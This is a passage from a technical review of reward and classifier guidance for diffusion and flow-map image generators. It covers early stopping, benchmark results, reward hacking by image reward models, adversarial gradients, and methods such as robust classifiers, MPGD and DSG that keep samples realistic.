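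The flow map's Jacobian M_t removes the part of the reward gradient that points off the surface of realistic images. If the flow map always lands on that surface, a small change w in the noisy sample can only move the endpoint along it, so M_t w is tangent to the surface. If n is the part of the reward gradient perpendicular to the surface, then w · M_tᵀn = M_t w · n = 0 for every w, so M_tᵀn = 0. A trained flow map lands only near the surface, so its Jacobian removes most of n at best. The argument also doesn't rule out movement along the surface towards realistic but very unusual images.

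### Variance and early stopping

The greedy formula makes samples less varied. For Gaussian data with variance σ² and the reward −(x − c)², Huang and colleagues derived the variance of the finished samples in three cases: σ² / (1 + 2λσ²) for the tilted distribution, σ² / (1 + πλσ)² for the exact solution of the control problem, and σ² exp(−2πλσ) for greedy guidance. The table gives the values for σ = 1.

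| λ | Tilted distribution | Exact control | Greedy guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.058 | 0.0019 |

λ has a different scale in each column, so it is fairer to compare the schemes when they have moved the mean equally far. When the mean has moved halfway to c, the tilted distribution has half the original variance, while exact control and greedy guidance both have a quarter and produce identically distributed samples. Greedy guidance therefore differs from exact control mainly in needing a smaller λ, and both produce less varied samples than the tilted distribution.

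Huang and colleagues' remedy is to stop guidance early and use the flow map to jump from there to the finished image. In the Gaussian case, they prove that some stopping point always restores the variance of exact control. With σ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, for example, guiding only the first 30% of the run preserves 85% of the standard deviation. Their formulas imply that the mean then moves only 15% of the way to c, as it would with a weaker λ.

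On real images, early stopping seems to do more than weaken the guidance. The next table shows GenEval scores with the best settings found for each stopping point.

| Guided part of the run | 30 NFE | 100 NFE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.748 | 0.779 |
| First three quarters | 0.745 | 0.787 |
| First half | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| First quarter | 0.768 | 0.800 |

This is probably because the first quarter of sampling determines what is in the picture and where, while later guidance mostly alters texture, which a preference model can score too highly. In restoration, early stopping helped only with few steps.

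### Results on GenEval

The working algorithm adds a few practical choices to the theory:

1. Start from three different noises, guide each for about half of the guided steps, and keep the one whose predicted endpoint has the highest reward.
2. At each step, jump to the next noise level with the flow map, predict the endpoint, and backpropagate the reward through the flow map.
3. Rescale the gradient to the length of the flow map's velocity times a constant, and move the sample.
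4. After a quarter of the run, jump straight to the finished image.

Step 3 allows the same settings to be used for different rewards, but the guidance strength is no longer the λ of the control problem. Step 1 is partly based on best-of-n.

The reward was Huang and colleagues' weighted sum of scores from ImageReward and three other models. GenEval uses an object detector that was not used for guidance, so it is a held-out measure. All methods except the one in the first row used the same flow map, a distilled version of FLUX.1-dev. The times are for one 512 × 512 image on an H100 GPU. Like D-Flow, ReNO optimises the starting noise, but it uses a few-step generator.

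| Method | GenEval | NFE | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.662 | 50 | no figure |
| Flow map, unguided | 0.668 | 8 | no figure |
| ReNO | 0.716 | 58 | 21.9 |
| Best of 32 | 0.758 | 128 | 13.1 |
| Flow map trajectory tilting | 0.771 | 1,400 | 337.5 |
| Flow map reward guidance | 0.770 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Flow map reward guidance | 0.800 | 100 | 24.8 |

Flow map reward guidance matched trajectory tilting with a seventieth of the evaluations and about a sixtieth of the time. Its lead over best-of-32 at 20 evaluations is small enough to be chance, given 553 prompts with four images each, but the method took less than half as long. The lead at 100 evaluations is more convincing. Sabour and colleagues had measured 0.79 for trajectory tilting with their own flow map, so the top of the ranking depends partly on who ran the test.

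The improvement was also uneven. Accuracy rose from the unguided flow map's 0.64 to 0.88 for counting and from 0.56 to 0.77 for matching colours to objects, but only from 0.21 to 0.29 for relative positions. Best-of-32 and trajectory tilting had the same weakness, so the reward models probably don't measure position well.

### Several endpoints instead of one

A deterministic flow map gives only one endpoint for each noisy sample, but the exact guidance term depends on the full distribution of possible endpoints. In *Diamond Maps*, Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026) built flow maps that also take fresh noise as input, so they return a different clean sample each time. Averaging exp(λr) over many of these samples gives the value function, but averaging over only a few leaves the bias that Dandapanthula and Boffi found.

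One version, the posterior Diamond map, learns to draw correct samples of the clean image given x_t, which is one noisy view of that image. During training, a teacher model starts a second view from pure noise and gradually denoises it while x_t stays fixed. At every moment, a suitable weighted average of the two views is equivalent to a single, less noisy sample, so an existing denoiser can process the pair without retraining. The Diamond map is trained to do this whole inner run in one evaluation. *Meta Flow Maps* (Potaptchik et al., 2026) independently developed the same kind of random flow map.

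The other version, the weighted Diamond map, reuses an ordinary flow map. It adds noise to x_t and jumps to the clean end, so each draw of noise gives a different image. These images don't have the right distribution, and the method corrects for this partly with the term

−‖x_t − a_t z‖² / (2 s_t²)

which is high when x_t is a plausible noisy version of the image z. In large latents the correction terms swamp the reward. For text-to-image tests, Holderrieth and colleagues therefore weighted the samples by reward alone and rescaled each part of the gradient to the same length, which gives up the guarantee of exactness.

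The comparison between Diamond maps and DPS is on image restoration. In 32-fold enlargement of ImageNet pictures, posterior Diamond maps gave the better trade-off across computing budgets and guidance strengths. For text prompts, the held-out comparison is with guidance through a single flow-map endpoint. On the FLUX flow map, weighted Diamond maps with 64 draws per guided step scored 0.785 on GenEval, against 0.737 for the single endpoint and 0.748 for best-of-64. They took 483 seconds per image, while single-endpoint guidance took 46.

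Huang and colleagues reached 0.800 with the same public flow map and a single endpoint. The two set-ups aren't equivalent, since the unguided flow map scored 0.57 in one and 0.668 in the other. Even so, early stopping and a choice of three starting noises may improve the score as much as 64 draws do. On SANA-Sprint, a much faster generator, weighted Diamond maps raised GenEval from 0.70 to 0.83 in 10 seconds, while best-of-n reached 0.79 in 15 seconds.

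### The price of a flow map

All the flow map methods need a flow map network, which most generators don't come with. Distilling one from the generator is a one-time step, after which it works with any differentiable reward. For FLUX.1-dev, this took Sabour and colleagues about four hours on eight A100 GPUs, far less than training a generator. Large flow maps are still scarcer than ordinary flow models.

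Distillation can also damage the generator. On UniGenBench++, the original FLUX.1-dev met the text-rendering criterion in 30% of its images, compared with 4% for Sabour's four-step flow map. Trajectory tilting raised the flow map's rate to 47%, using 3,840 network evaluations and a reward model that could judge the lettering.

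## Why can guided images score high and look wrong?

Guided images can score high and look wrong for three separate reasons. The reward may measure something other than what people want. Its gradient may point towards faint patterns that raise the score without changing what the picture shows. And guidance may push the noisy sample into regions that the denoiser never saw in training, where its predictions are unreliable. (Guidance can also overshoot when none of these faults is present, as in Dandapanthula and Boffi's Gaussian example.)

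Best-of-n helps tell the causes apart because it uses the reward without a gradient or a guided sampler. If the images it selects are also garish, the reward is at fault. If only the guided images look wrong, the gradient or the sampler is the more likely cause.

### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect stand-in for a goal until results on the goal itself get worse. Image rewards have known flaws. HPSv2, for example, gives higher scores to images with bright lighting, vivid colours and busy compositions, according to *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025). *MIRA* (2025) notes that optimising the starting noise for reward alone often produces high-contrast, oversaturated images.

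Some of these faults can appear in realistic images, so a check for realism alone would miss them. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), researchers used ReNO to optimise pictures of varied people for HPS or ImageReward, and the subjects converged to White people. Both reward models also generally ranked pictures of White people highest.

Guided images can score high and look wrong even with an exact sampler. Suppose the measured reward is the true reward plus an error, and the two are independent and Gaussian across the images the model generates without guidance, with variances σ_r² and σ_e². Tilting by exp(λ × measured reward) then raises the average true reward by λσ_r² and the average error by λσ_e². If the error has a quarter of the true reward's variance, a fifth of the average gain in measured reward comes from error, however small λ is.

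### The gap between predicted and true reward

Nobody knows the true human preference for a newly generated image, so it is hard to measure how much of a gain in reward is false. In *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by replacing the last layer of ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, with random weights and treating its output as the true reward. This network gave higher scores to colourful natural scenes than to dull ones. They used it to score the CIFAR-10 training pictures, added a little noise to the scores, and trained a second network to predict these scores from noisy images.

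The second network then guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards a target reward y, using the gradient of −(y − prediction)² / (2σ²). Li and colleagues tried five targets from 1 to 16 and five values of the guidance weight 1/σ², with 100 images for each combination. At every weight, a higher target raised the predicted reward and widened the gap between it and the true reward. The images became more colourful, but their quality declined. The predictor was trained on small everyday photographs, so it was probably least accurate on the unusual images that strong guidance tends to produce.

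In two other tests, the diffusion model received the target reward as an input, so sampling used no reward gradient. One test generated product designs, each a list of 64 numbers confined to a 16-dimensional subspace, and the true reward included a penalty for leaving the subspace. As the target increased, the average true reward at first rose by almost the same amount, then fell as the designs left the subspace. The other test generated movements for a simulated hopping robot. Its actual reward fell once the target passed 320, although the theoretical maximum was 400. Adversarial gradients can't explain these declines, because requesting rewards at or beyond the edge of the training data was enough to cause them.

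### Adversarial gradients

Guidance follows the same kind of gradient used to build adversarial examples, and the changes that fool a network are often too small to see.

Small changes to an image can raise its reward a lot, partly because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a reward is locally linear and equally sensitive to each of the 196,608 numbers in a 256 × 256 colour picture. Changing every number by one grey level in the direction that raises the reward then has about 443 times the typical effect of moving each one a grey level up or down at random, although the two changes are equally hard to see.

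*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as this kind of attack and reports that reward models tend to be least robust where their loss surface is sharp. According to *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), reward models are also oversensitive to fine detail, so gradient ascent changes texture before layout. In an experiment in *Inference-Time Search Using Side Information for Diffusion-Based Image Reconstruction* (2025) that held the random noise fixed, reward gradients likewise added wrinkles and texture to reconstructed faces but barely altered their overall structure.

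Unlike an ordinary attack, guidance includes a denoiser that removes part of each adversarial pattern before the next step, but enough can survive to spoil the image. Shen and colleagues guided an ImageNet model towards "indigo bird" with the ordinary ResNet-50 classifier and plotted the loss at each step for one successful and one failed image. The failed image also reached a low loss, so the classifier's score didn't reveal the failure. Two images can't show how often this happens.

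To see what the gradients contained, Shen and colleagues followed them without a diffusion model. They started from a random background and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps towards "cock" or "goldfinch". The ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. A noise-conditional classifier, given a noise level that fell over the steps, produced pictures that resembled the bird. A classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks produced more vivid ones. The abstract of the published version calls the bad gradients "misaligned" instead of adversarial, which is arguably the better word because nobody is attacking the classifier.

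### Why noisy training images give smoother gradients

Shen and colleagues explain the difference between the classifiers with the Lipschitz constant, a measure of how abruptly a function can change. If the constant is L, moving the input a distance d never changes the output by more than Ld. Consider a loss ℓ whose size never exceeds C but which may jump suddenly, so that no such L exists. Averaging it over Gaussian noise gives

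ℓ̄(x) = E[ℓ(x + s_t ε)]

and this average has a Lipschitz constant of at most C√(2/π) / s_t, or about 0.8C / s_t. The proof is short. The slope of ℓ̄ in a unit direction u is E[ℓ(x + s_t ε)(u·ε)] / s_t. The loss is at most C in size, and the average size of u·ε is √(2/π).

At s_t = 0.9, moving the input by 0.01 can change the averaged loss by at most 0.9% of C. At s_t = 0.01, the limit is 80% of C. The gradient becomes smoother too, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2C / s_t². (The paper prints 2C / s_t, but the integral in its proof gives the square.)

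The bound applies only loosely to noise-conditional classifiers, because it describes a clean classifier averaged over added noise, while a noise-conditional classifier learns the average over all clean images that could have produced x_t. In the toy data set of −1s and +1s, the slope of the ideal noisy classifier's probability is at most a_t / (2s_t²). With a_t² + s_t² = 1, that is about 0.27 at s_t = 0.9, below the bound of 0.89. At s_t = 0.1 the slope reaches 50, far above the bound of 8. The argument is therefore most convincing at high noise, when the sampler sets the image's layout.

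Training-free guidance lacks this smoothing because the reward model scores x̂_0 directly. Rough gradients also make sampling less accurate. Shen and colleagues bound the error of a DDIM sampler by a constant times (1 + L)h, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the guided noise estimate and h is the largest sampling step size. A rougher classifier therefore needs more steps to reach the same accuracy.

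### Random augmentation and Polyak steps

Shen and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem. To counter adversarial gradients, they made altered copies of x̂_0 at every step by shifting, resizing, recolouring or cutting pieces out of it, and averaged the gradients, much as the CLIP notebooks did. This takes far fewer copies than averaging over Gaussian noise, because shifts and colour changes vary in far fewer ways than noise. With ten altered copies, the image began to show the target bird's colour and shape after 1,000 gradient steps on the ordinary ResNet-50.

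Augmentation added little computation time. Each step took 0.541 seconds without it, 0.571 with 10 copies and 0.625 with 30. But those times are for a small CLIP model, and a reward model with billions of parameters would add much more.

The step-size factor η‖ε̂‖ / ‖g‖² is meant to counter slow convergence. It is a version of the Polyak step size that uses ‖ε̂‖ in place of the unknown gap between the current loss and the lowest possible one. In a test with 50 sampling steps, FreeDoM's usual step size couldn't make faces look left when most unguided faces looked right, but the Polyak step size could.

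The table compares FreeDoM with and without the two remedies on 1,000 faces for each kind of condition. Distance measures how poorly the images match the condition, and lower is better in every column.

| Condition | Distance, FreeDoM | Distance, with both | FID, FreeDoM | FID, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation map | 1,657 | 1,576 | 38.65 | 33.31 |
| Sketch | 34.21 | 30.41 | 52.18 | 41.26 |
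| Text | 11.17 | 10.72 | 46.13 | 41.25 |

On an ImageNet model guided by text, CLIP similarity rose from 25.9 to 27.7. Shen and colleagues measured it with a larger CLIP model than the one that guided sampling, but the two models may well share weaknesses. The lower FIDs are better evidence, because purely adversarial gains would lower the guidance distance without making the faces more realistic.

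These image tests don't separate the effects of the two remedies, but a test on human motion does. Its loss was a simple formula that penalized missing a target position or hitting an obstacle, so Shen and colleagues left out augmentation. For a walking figure, the Polyak step cut the target error from 1.64 to 0.43 and the obstacle penalty from 7.55 to 0.31. Using a better step size alone is riskier when the reward is a neural network, because it also speeds up progress along an adversarial direction.

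No method in the image tests could follow prompts with terms such as "left to" or "below". Shen and colleagues attribute this failure to CLIP itself. Smoothing a gradient can't add information the reward model lacks. They also concede that augmentation doesn't completely remove adversarial gradients, and that removing them completely would require further training.

Developers now build some of this robustness into the reward model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million human votes between images from more than 100 generators. Its developers randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images and added pixel noise. When they used the model to train a generator, they still added a separate penalty for the kinds of reward hacking they had observed, so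 varying the images was probably not enough to prevent it.

### Gradients that point off the data

A smooth gradient can still push a sample away from anything in the training data. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studies this for data that lie exactly in a flat subspace, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. Naive guidance adds the reward's gradient at the noisy sample itself. If that gradient points off the plane, guidance keeps pushing the sample out while the denoiser pulls it back. The paper proves that, for a linear reward of this kind, the finished samples stay off the plane by at least a fixed multiple of the guidance weight.

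Taking the gradient through the clean-image estimate avoids this. All clean samples lie in the plane, so their variance perpendicular to it is zero. The covariance filter in the denoiser Jacobian J therefore removes the perpendicular part of the gradient. This holds for any data distribution within the subspace.

Guo and colleagues checked this with 64-dimensional data confined to a 16-dimensional subspace. The reward was 10 − (θ·x − 3)², and the part of θ pointing off the subspace was nine times as long as the part within it. They compared the gradient taken through the prediction with the shortcut of treating J as the identity, which pushed samples along θ itself in proportion to how far the clean-sample estimate fell short of a target reward. The shortcut moved samples much further off the subspace. In another test, with data filling a 64-dimensional ball, the gradient through the prediction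 also kept samples closer to the ball than the shortcut did at the same reward.

Real images get less protection because a trained network only approximates the ideal J, and photographs don't lie exactly on a smooth surface. The failed "indigo bird" image also came from a gradient taken through the prediction.

Within the data's subspace, only the pull of the denoiser limits how far a sample moves. For a simplified model with a linear score and a concave reward f, Guo and colleagues show that repeated rounds of guidance bring the average sample to the point in the subspace that maximises

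f(x) − (κ/2)(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training data, and stronger guidance makes κ smaller. The penalty rises fastest in directions where the data vary least. In the theorem, κ must exceed a measure of the reward's curvature, so the penalty never vanishes.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this pull didn't keep the images photographic. The reward was again a ResNet-18 with a random last layer. As the reward rose, the images changed from realistic pictures with detailed backgrounds to abstract, stylised ones.

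Methods that optimise the starting noise have a related weakness, even when they keep it close to ordinary Gaussian noise. *MIRA* proves that two starting noises can be close together and still lead to very different distributions of images.

### How the network's output affects drift

J and the reward gradient both depend on x̂_0, and some networks estimate it more accurately than others. Lee and Lee (2026) point out in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* that converting a noise or velocity prediction into x̂_0 rescales the network's error.

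| Network predicts | Formula for x̂_0 | Error in x̂_0 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | (x_t − s_t ε̂) / a_t | s_t / a_t times the error in the noise |
| Velocity (flow matching) | x_t − t v | t times the error in the velocity |
| Clean image | The output itself | The error in the output |

With the flow-matching schedule, s_t / a_t is 19 at t = 0.95 and 99 at t = 0.99. A small error in the predicted noise can therefore ruin x̂_0 early in sampling, when the denoiser's pull towards realistic images is also weakest.

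The formulas alone don't prove that noise prediction is worse. At high noise, x_t is almost all noise, so the noise is easy to predict. For ideal networks, the error in the predicted noise is exactly a_t / s_t times the error in the predicted clean image, which cancels the multiplication by s_t / a_t when the noise prediction is converted to a clean image. The disadvantage comes only from the extra error of real networks, and Lee and Lee cite evidence that this extra error doesn't vanish at high noise.

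They also argue that the extra error grows with image size. A noise predictor for 256 × 256 pictures must get 196,608 independent numbers right, while ImageNet photographs appear to vary in only 26 to 43 independent ways. If errors grow with the square root of these counts, the noise error is 68 to 87 times as large as the clean-image error before either is multiplied. This gap probably matters more than the multiplication. With constant errors and guidance starting at a_t = 0.01, Lee and Lee's formula for the error accumulated over the run multiplies the noise error by only 3.6 and the clean-image error by 1.

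To isolate the effect, they trained three small networks that differed only in what they predicted. The data were points scattered closely around two crossed lines in a plane, which they embedded in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. They guided the samples towards one line with a classifier and counted a sample as on the data if it lay within the distance from the line that covers 95% of real points. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 samples that passed.

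| Network predicts | 2 dimensions | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sample | 100 | 100 | 72.4 | 93.3 |
| Velocity | 96.2 | 91.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 |
| Noise | 65.8 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 0.5 |

The order was the same for points on two half-circles, where the rates at 512 dimensions were 85.8%, 11.2% and 0.0%. The dip to 72.4% has no obvious explanation, and each network was trained only once.

Some of the collapse at 512 dimensions probably has little to do with guidance. The networks' hidden layers were 256 units wide, which is too narrow to carry 512 independent noise values, whereas a position in the plane takes only two numbers. The published rates all come from guided runs, so we can't tell from them how many unguided samples would have passed. The test also projects each sample back onto the plane before measuring it, so it ignores drift in the other 510 dimensions.

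### A benchmark with 143 bird species

Lee and Lee then compared four ImageNet generators on a harder version of Ye and colleagues' bird task. They matched 143 species to 30 ImageNet bird classes. Classifier-free guidance steered each image towards the broad class, such as hummingbirds, and DPS steered it towards one species. They scored the images with a different classifier from the one used to guide them. For each setting, they generated 9,152 images, and they reported results at several guidance strengths.

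Ordinary FID compares the guided images with all of ImageNet. It rises when images get worse, but also when guidance succeeds, because pictures of one species are less varied than ImageNet. Lee and Lee therefore added an FID against real photographs of birds, which should fall if guidance makes the images more like real members of the target classes. Without guidance, the judging classifier labelled about 14% of images as the requested species. The table gives the results at nearly equal accuracy, except for PixelFlow, whose accuracy never exceeded 20.5%.

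| Model | Predicts | Works on | Accuracy | ImageNet FID | Bird FID | Bird FID, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | Noise | Latents | 26.7% | 6.7 | 38.1 | 42.8 |
| SiT-XL/2 | Velocity | Latents | 26.6% | 8.2 | 34.7 | 41.6 |
| PixelFlow | Velocity | Pixels | 20.5% | 6.5 | 38.1 | 44.1 |
| JiT-H/16 | Clean image | Pixels | 26.6% | 6.9 | 32.9 | 41.0 |

DiT and JiT look equally good by accuracy and ImageNet FID, but their bird FIDs differ by 5.2 points. About 1.8 points of that difference existed before guidance. The two models ranked in the same order with two other guidance methods and on a set of 34 butterfly species.

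The models differed more under stronger guidance. PixelFlow's bird FID fell to 36.2 and then climbed to 47.7, a clear sign of drift. JiT's kept falling to 30.6 and rose only to 31.4 at the highest strength. DiT reached the highest accuracy, 29.6%, but many of its pictures repeated the same poses against dark backgrounds. Its recall, which measures variety, never rose above about 0.49, while JiT's reached 0.59. DiT's bird FID still kept improving, to 36.7, so that measure alone would not have revealed the repetition.

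The bird FID can also improve when guidance produces the wrong species. Lee and Lee pooled all the guided images and compared them with about 90,000 photographs of 525 species, including hundreds that were not requested. Because the photographs are cropped so that the bird fills at least half the frame, enlarging the bird might also improve the score.

The ImageNet models also differ in architecture. JiT works directly on pixels and DiT on latents, so we can't be certain that the prediction target caused the 5.2-point gap. Lee and Lee answer that a JiT trained to predict noise barely works even without guidance, with an FID of 372 against 8.6 for clean-image prediction. That explains why they ran no controlled comparison at this scale, but it doesn't replace one. Model size probably doesn't explain the gap, because a JiT with 131 million parameters reached a bird FID of 31.3, better than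 the much larger DiT and SiT. The fairest comparison is between DiT and SiT, which share an architecture, training data and latent space. SiT's bird FID was 3.4 points lower at equal accuracy, although the two used different samplers.

Results for style transfer were mixed. At the strongest guidance, DiT's images were so distorted that a classifier recognised the original subject in only 1.5% of them, which supports Lee and Lee's account. But SiT did better than JiT over part of the range. At one setting, SiT had a style distance of 5.32 and 71% of its subjects were still recognisable, compared with 64% for JiT at a similar distance of 5.35. Clean-image prediction seems to make guidance more robust in most of these tests, but other factors also matter.

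### Measures that miss drift

Lee and Lee also surveyed how 17 papers from 2022 to 2025 evaluated their guidance methods. Fifteen, including all the papers on reward gradients, used no measure that Lee and Lee consider sensitive to drift. The other two reported precision and recall for methods that alter the network's attention and use no external reward.

The standard is strict, since many of the 15 reported FID, which does respond to badly distorted images. The survey's other findings are harder to dismiss. FreeDoM's evaluation and the tests of manifold-preserving guidance on faces both scored images with the same networks that guided them. Even when a separate classifier does the scoring, it may share the guiding classifier's weaknesses and accept the same adversarial patterns.

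Sample sizes were often too small as well. Only the two attention papers always computed FID on the recommended 50,000 images. Most others used between 1,000 and 2,048, so small differences in FID between the methods they compare may be due to chance.

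## Which methods keep guided samples realistic?

Guided samples stay more realistic if the reward is harder to fool, if guidance moves the clean-image estimate only in realistic directions, or if each sampling step resembles a step the model would take without guidance. All three approaches have had some success, but none is a complete cure. (Reward damping and early stopping work differently, by weakening the guidance over part of the run.)

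### Classifiers trained against attacks

Ordinary training does little to constrain a classifier's gradient. Adding a ripple such as 0.01 sin(1000x) to a log-probability changes its value by at most 0.01, which hardly affects the training loss, but changes its slope by up to 10. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) constrained the gradient more by using adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered to fool it.

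They used the same architecture as Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-conditional classifier and trained it from scratch on ImageNet at 128 × 128. Each training example goes through three steps:

1. Add a random level of noise to a labelled image.
2. Follow the classifier's gradient for up to seven steps to make the correct label less likely, keeping the total change below a length of 0.5. Stop as soon as the classifier is wrong.
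3. Train the classifier to give the altered image its correct label.

An alteration of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 49,152 numbers in an image of this size, changes each by less than a third of a grey level. Stopping early matters because full attacks on very noisy images would overwhelm the classifier at the start of training.

This training also makes the gradients look more like objects. Near a given image, an attack of length 0.5 can lower the log-probability by about 0.5 times the gradient's length, so adversarial training penalises long gradients. A classifier that relies on many faint textures is easy to attack because small changes to all of them add up. Large features such as a hen's comb are safer to rely on, since removing one takes a much bigger change. Following a robust classifier's gradient therefore tends to add or strengthen such features. In the examples Kawar and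 colleagues show, the gradient highlights the object with much less speckle than the ordinary classifier's gradient.

They also cite a proof that a classifier's gradients can be arbitrary, but it doesn't apply to guidance. The proof relies on the fact that adding the same function to every class's output leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, in which the added function cancels. The ripple example doesn't have this flaw.

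The table gives results for 50,000 images from a diffusion model that also takes the class label as input. Each classifier used its best guidance strength.

| Classifier | λ | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no guidance | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The robust classifier's lower recall comes from its higher guidance strength. With both classifiers at λ = 1, the robust one had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53). It was at least as good on both measures at all five strengths tested. The improvement in FID was small, and even smaller on CIFAR-10 (7.58 against 7.62).

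Kawar's team also showed people 200 pairs of images, each pair made from the same random seed, and asked which image was more realistic and better matched the class. They collected about 25 answers per pair. Of the answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's image, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one's, and the rest were "same". Excluding the "same" answers, a majority preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary one's in 31.5%.

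The attack adds as many as seven gradient computations to every training step. Adversarial training also usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images, but Kawar and colleagues give no accuracy figures for theirs. An existing robust classifier can't replace it, because it wouldn't have been trained on noisy images.

For models of human preference, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* calls adversarial training impractical, because it would take a larger model and more labelled data. Instead, the paper keeps the existing reward model and computes the reward at

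x − ρ ∇r / ‖∇r‖

This is approximately the lowest-scoring image within distance ρ of x. The score falls sharply there if it depends on an exact pattern of pixels, but should change little if it depends on the picture's content. Random augmentation has a similar aim but averages over altered images instead of finding the worst one. The paper tested this method only in fine-tuning, but the same reward could be used in guidance.

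### Moving the clean image in realistic directions

A sampler can also keep the reward unchanged and discard the part of its gradient that would make samples unrealistic. *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (He, Murata and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, usually called MPGD.

One theory assumes that clean images lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional pixel space. Noise pushes an image out of the subspace in d − k perpendicular directions, with variance s_t² in each. By Pythagoras, the noisy sample is then about s_t √(d − k) from the scaled subspace. When d − k is large, this distance hardly varies, so the denoiser learns only from samples in a thin shell. Guidance that moves a sample off the shell gives the denoiser an input unlike its training data.

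MPGD moves the clean-image estimate by c∇r(x̂_0), where c is a step size, and then adds back the unchanged noise estimate. If ∇r lies in the subspace, the next noisy sample moves parallel to the subspace and stays at the right distance from it. The theorem also assumes an ideal denoiser. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) explains that CFG++ makes a similar change to classifier-free guidance by guiding the clean-image estimate but adding back the unguided noise estimate.

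A reward gradient usually doesn't lie in the subspace, so He and colleagues project it onto the subspace with an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. One version computes the reward of the reconstruction and backpropagates through the autoencoder. Moving the input perpendicular to the subspace wouldn't change a perfect autoencoder's output, so the gradient would have no perpendicular part. Another version compresses x̂_0, takes the gradient step on the compressed image and decodes the result.

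Latent diffusion models already have an autoencoder, so MPGD needs no extra projection with them. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) relies on this to steer latent diffusion models away from unsafe images. But a latent still has thousands of numbers, while photographs appear to vary in only a few dozen independent ways, so decoding rules out only some unrealistic changes.

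The table shows results from a test with 1,000 faces, where the reward was similarity to a reference face. KID, like FID, compares features of generated and real images. Lower is better for all the measures.

| Method | KID | Distance to reference face | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.0442 | 1.391 | 3.4 |
| FreeDoM | 0.0452 | 0.569 | 10.7 |
| MPGD without projection | 0.0473 | 0.516 | 5.8 |
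| MPGD, reward of the reconstruction | 0.0467 | 0.531 | 7.8 |
| MPGD, step on the compressed image | 0.0445 | 0.579 | 6.9 |

Projection made the faces slightly more realistic, but they matched the reference less closely. The version that works on the compressed image did about as well as FreeDoM on both measures and took two thirds as long.

MPGD also used less memory than FreeDoM on Stable Diffusion, where the reward was similarity to a painting's style. It took 19.8 seconds and 15.5 GB per image, compared with 26.5 seconds and 17.3 GB for FreeDoM. Its images were closer to the painting's style, with a style distance of 441 compared with 499 for FreeDoM, but their CLIP similarity to the prompt fell to 26.6, compared with 30.1 for FreeDoM and 31.6 without guidance.

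The theory's weakest assumption is that realistic images lie in a flat subspace. If they lie on a curved surface, a step along the tangent leaves that surface. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent step of 0.5 ends 12% too far from the centre, and a step of 0.1 ends 0.5% too far. The clean-image estimate usually lies off the surface too, because it is an average of many points on it.

Omitting the denoiser Jacobian can itself cause drift, because the Jacobian filters out unrealistic changes even when the surface is curved. Huang and colleagues got better results with preference rewards when they kept their flow map's Jacobian. An autoencoder is only a partial substitute, because it applies the same filter at every noise level and so doesn't preserve what earlier steps settled.

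### Fixing the length of the step

A spherical constraint avoids both the autoencoder and the flat subspace. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion*, start from the random step of an ordinary sampler,

x_u = μ + σε

where μ is the predicted mean, σ is the size of the step's noise and ε is Gaussian. Like other Gaussian draws in many dimensions, σε has a nearly constant length. It is about σ√n in n dimensions, or 443σ for a 256 × 256 colour picture. Unguided samples therefore land very near a sphere around μ, and this method, called DSG, keeps guided samples on that sphere.

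If the reward is roughly linear over the step, the best point on the sphere is straight along the gradient g, at μ + σ√n g/‖g‖. Going all the way there would leave no randomness, so DSG mixes this step with an ordinary random one:

(1 − w) σε + w σ√n g/‖g‖

DSG then rescales the result to length σ√n. The weight w runs from 0 (no guidance) to 1 (no randomness). The gradient g still passes through the denoiser, so DSG still needs the denoiser's Jacobian. It adds a few lines of code and almost no running time. Yang and colleagues added DSG to DPS, Universal Guidance and FreeDoM, and report better images with larger guidance steps, which allowed them to use fewer sampling steps.

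They attribute drift to the Jensen gap and prove that, for a strongly convex loss and Gaussian uncertainty, the gap grows with the total variance of the possible clean images. But samples don't necessarily drift when the gap is large. With Gaussian data and a quadratic reward, for example, the gap is constant, so it doesn't change the gradient.

DSG also has practical limits. It needs a random sampler, because a deterministic one has σ = 0, which shrinks the sphere to a point. The guided part of the step doesn't get smaller as the sample approaches its target, because the formula discards the gradient's length. A DSG step is also atypical even though its length is right. With w = 0.1 it moves about 49σ along the gradient, while an ordinary random step moves about one σ along any chosen direction.

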